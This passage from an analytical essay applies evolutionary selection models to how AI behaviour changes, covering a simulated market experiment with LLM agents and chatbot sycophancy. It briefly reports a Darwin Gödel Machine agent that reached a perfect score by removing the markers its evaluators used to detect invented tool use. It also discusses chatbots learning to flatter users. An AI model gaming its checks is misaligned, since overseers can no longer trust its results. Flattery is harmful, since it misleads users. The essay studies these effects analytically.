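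| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 | Almost entirely within-lineage |

The Darwinian process is slow here because the better lineage is so rare at first. When learning has nearly finished, that lineage usually still makes up far less than 1% of the population, so its growth contributes almost nothing. This fits the expectation that developers who can retrain quickly will produce large within-lineage terms. But the numbers depend on the chosen learning rate and starting share, and a generation in the model has no fixed length in months.

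The model also shows why a within-lineage term doesn't measure design alone. A single variant closes a quarter of the remaining gap on average, while the best of ten variants closes about 45%, so choosing among them adds roughly 20 percentage points. This is the same split between direction and choice as before, and the within-lineage term includes both.

Lo and Zhao then give the agent an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent approaches that target as fast as before, and generating more variants only gets it there sooner. They cite a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of agents that modify their own code. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that its evaluators used to detect invented tool use.

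In the model, natural selection eventually repairs the damage, because lineages grow according to their actual success rather than the evaluator's opinion. For chatbots, this would appear as a positive within-lineage term for flattery, followed by a negative sorting term as users left the families that had learned to flatter. The repair is slow if the wrong target is close to the right one. In a real market it may not happen at all, because the people who give the thumbs-up also choose the chatbot, and if they like flattery in both roles, their choices provide no independent check on their ratings.

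### A simulated market with a neutral control

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on selection. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each round they received the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for any answer. A wrong answer cost 500 units in one market, while in the other there was no penalty for mistakes but each output token cost one unit.

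When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it by having Claude rewrite the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors "with variation". Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew the payment rule, and the agents received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have planned to exploit the rule.

A third, neutral condition had no money. Two random agents disappeared each round, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents took their places. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

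| Condition | Accuracy, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy pays | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

When tokens cost money, accuracy collapsed even though nothing penalized it directly. Agents that wrote out their working were more accurate but used more tokens, and the correlation between the two traits was 0.82. Prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" came to dominate. Selection against token use had also lowered accuracy, which is an example of confounded sorting where the cause is known.

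The neutral condition shows the effect of rewriting without selection. Claude may tend to add instructions to work carefully whenever it varies a prompt, which would raise accuracy in any market. The rise from 38% to 67% in this condition was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117), but it is too large to ignore. Measured against the neutral condition, selection accounts for 27 of the 57 points gained in the market that rewarded accuracy. An analyst who had seen only that market might have credited selection with all 57. In the token market, selection accounts for −57 points, about twice the observed fall, because it also offset the upward drift.

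The comparison between the accuracy market and the neutral condition is inexact because the market replaced fewer agents per round (0.74, against two). It therefore had fewer rewrites and perhaps less drift, in which case selection contributed more than 27 points. The token market replaced agents at almost the same rate as the neutral condition, so that comparison is more exact.

The neutral runs also show sorting without selection. On average, only 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages survived to the last round, and the largest made up 32% of the final population, purely by chance. In the token market, the leading lineage averaged 93%. Pilgrim and colleagues have released their data, so an analyst could apply the Price equation to each run, with founders as lineages, and compare the sorting terms with those of the neutral runs. Real chatbot markets have no neutral condition. The nearest substitute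 would be a simulation that moves users at random, at the observed rate, to show how large a sorting term chance alone would produce.

The experiment shows that selection can change AI behaviour without anyone intending the result. It cannot show that this happens in the real market, because the researchers built in the copying, the variation and the bankruptcies. The experiment had no human customers, no brands or prices to choose, and only one underlying model. No developer looked at the silent calculators and rewrote them. A real developer would probably notice accuracy falling to 10%, but perhaps not a slow rise in flattery that customers liked.

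### Results that would distinguish the accounts

On a Darwinian account, AI behaviour changes mainly because variants that succeed with users spread, whether or not anyone intended it. On a design account, behaviour changes mainly because developers decide how a model should behave and train it accordingly. The predictions of the two accounts differ once the analyst has more than the two basic terms.

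| Result | Which account it favours |
|---|---|
| Families that flatter more gain share after controls for price, capability and defaults, and users respond when flattery alone changes | Darwinian |
| Candidates lie on both sides of the current version, and developers launch those that users rate highest | Darwinian |
| Flattery keeps returning in launched versions although developers train against it | Darwinian |
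| The average candidate moves in a direction that the developer announced beforehand | Design |
| Developers keep a revision that costs them users | Design |
| Growth is unrelated to flattery after the same controls, and approval does not affect which candidates win | Design |
| A large within-lineage term | Both |
| A large sorting term without controls | Both |
| Developers study user feedback and then train for what users like | Both |

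The last row is hard to assign because the developer has foresight but takes its goal from users. Participants in the PNAS debate disagree about this kind of case.

The April 2025 update has features of both accounts. A Darwinian account would predict that sycophancy could increase after a favourable test with users, contrary to OpenAI's published guidelines, as it did. OpenAI then deliberately removed it within days, as a design account would predict. The removal was fast largely because the behaviour was so conspicuous. A fairer test would follow many smaller revisions and, where the developer's announced direction conflicted with what users had rated highly, count how often flattery moved toward each.
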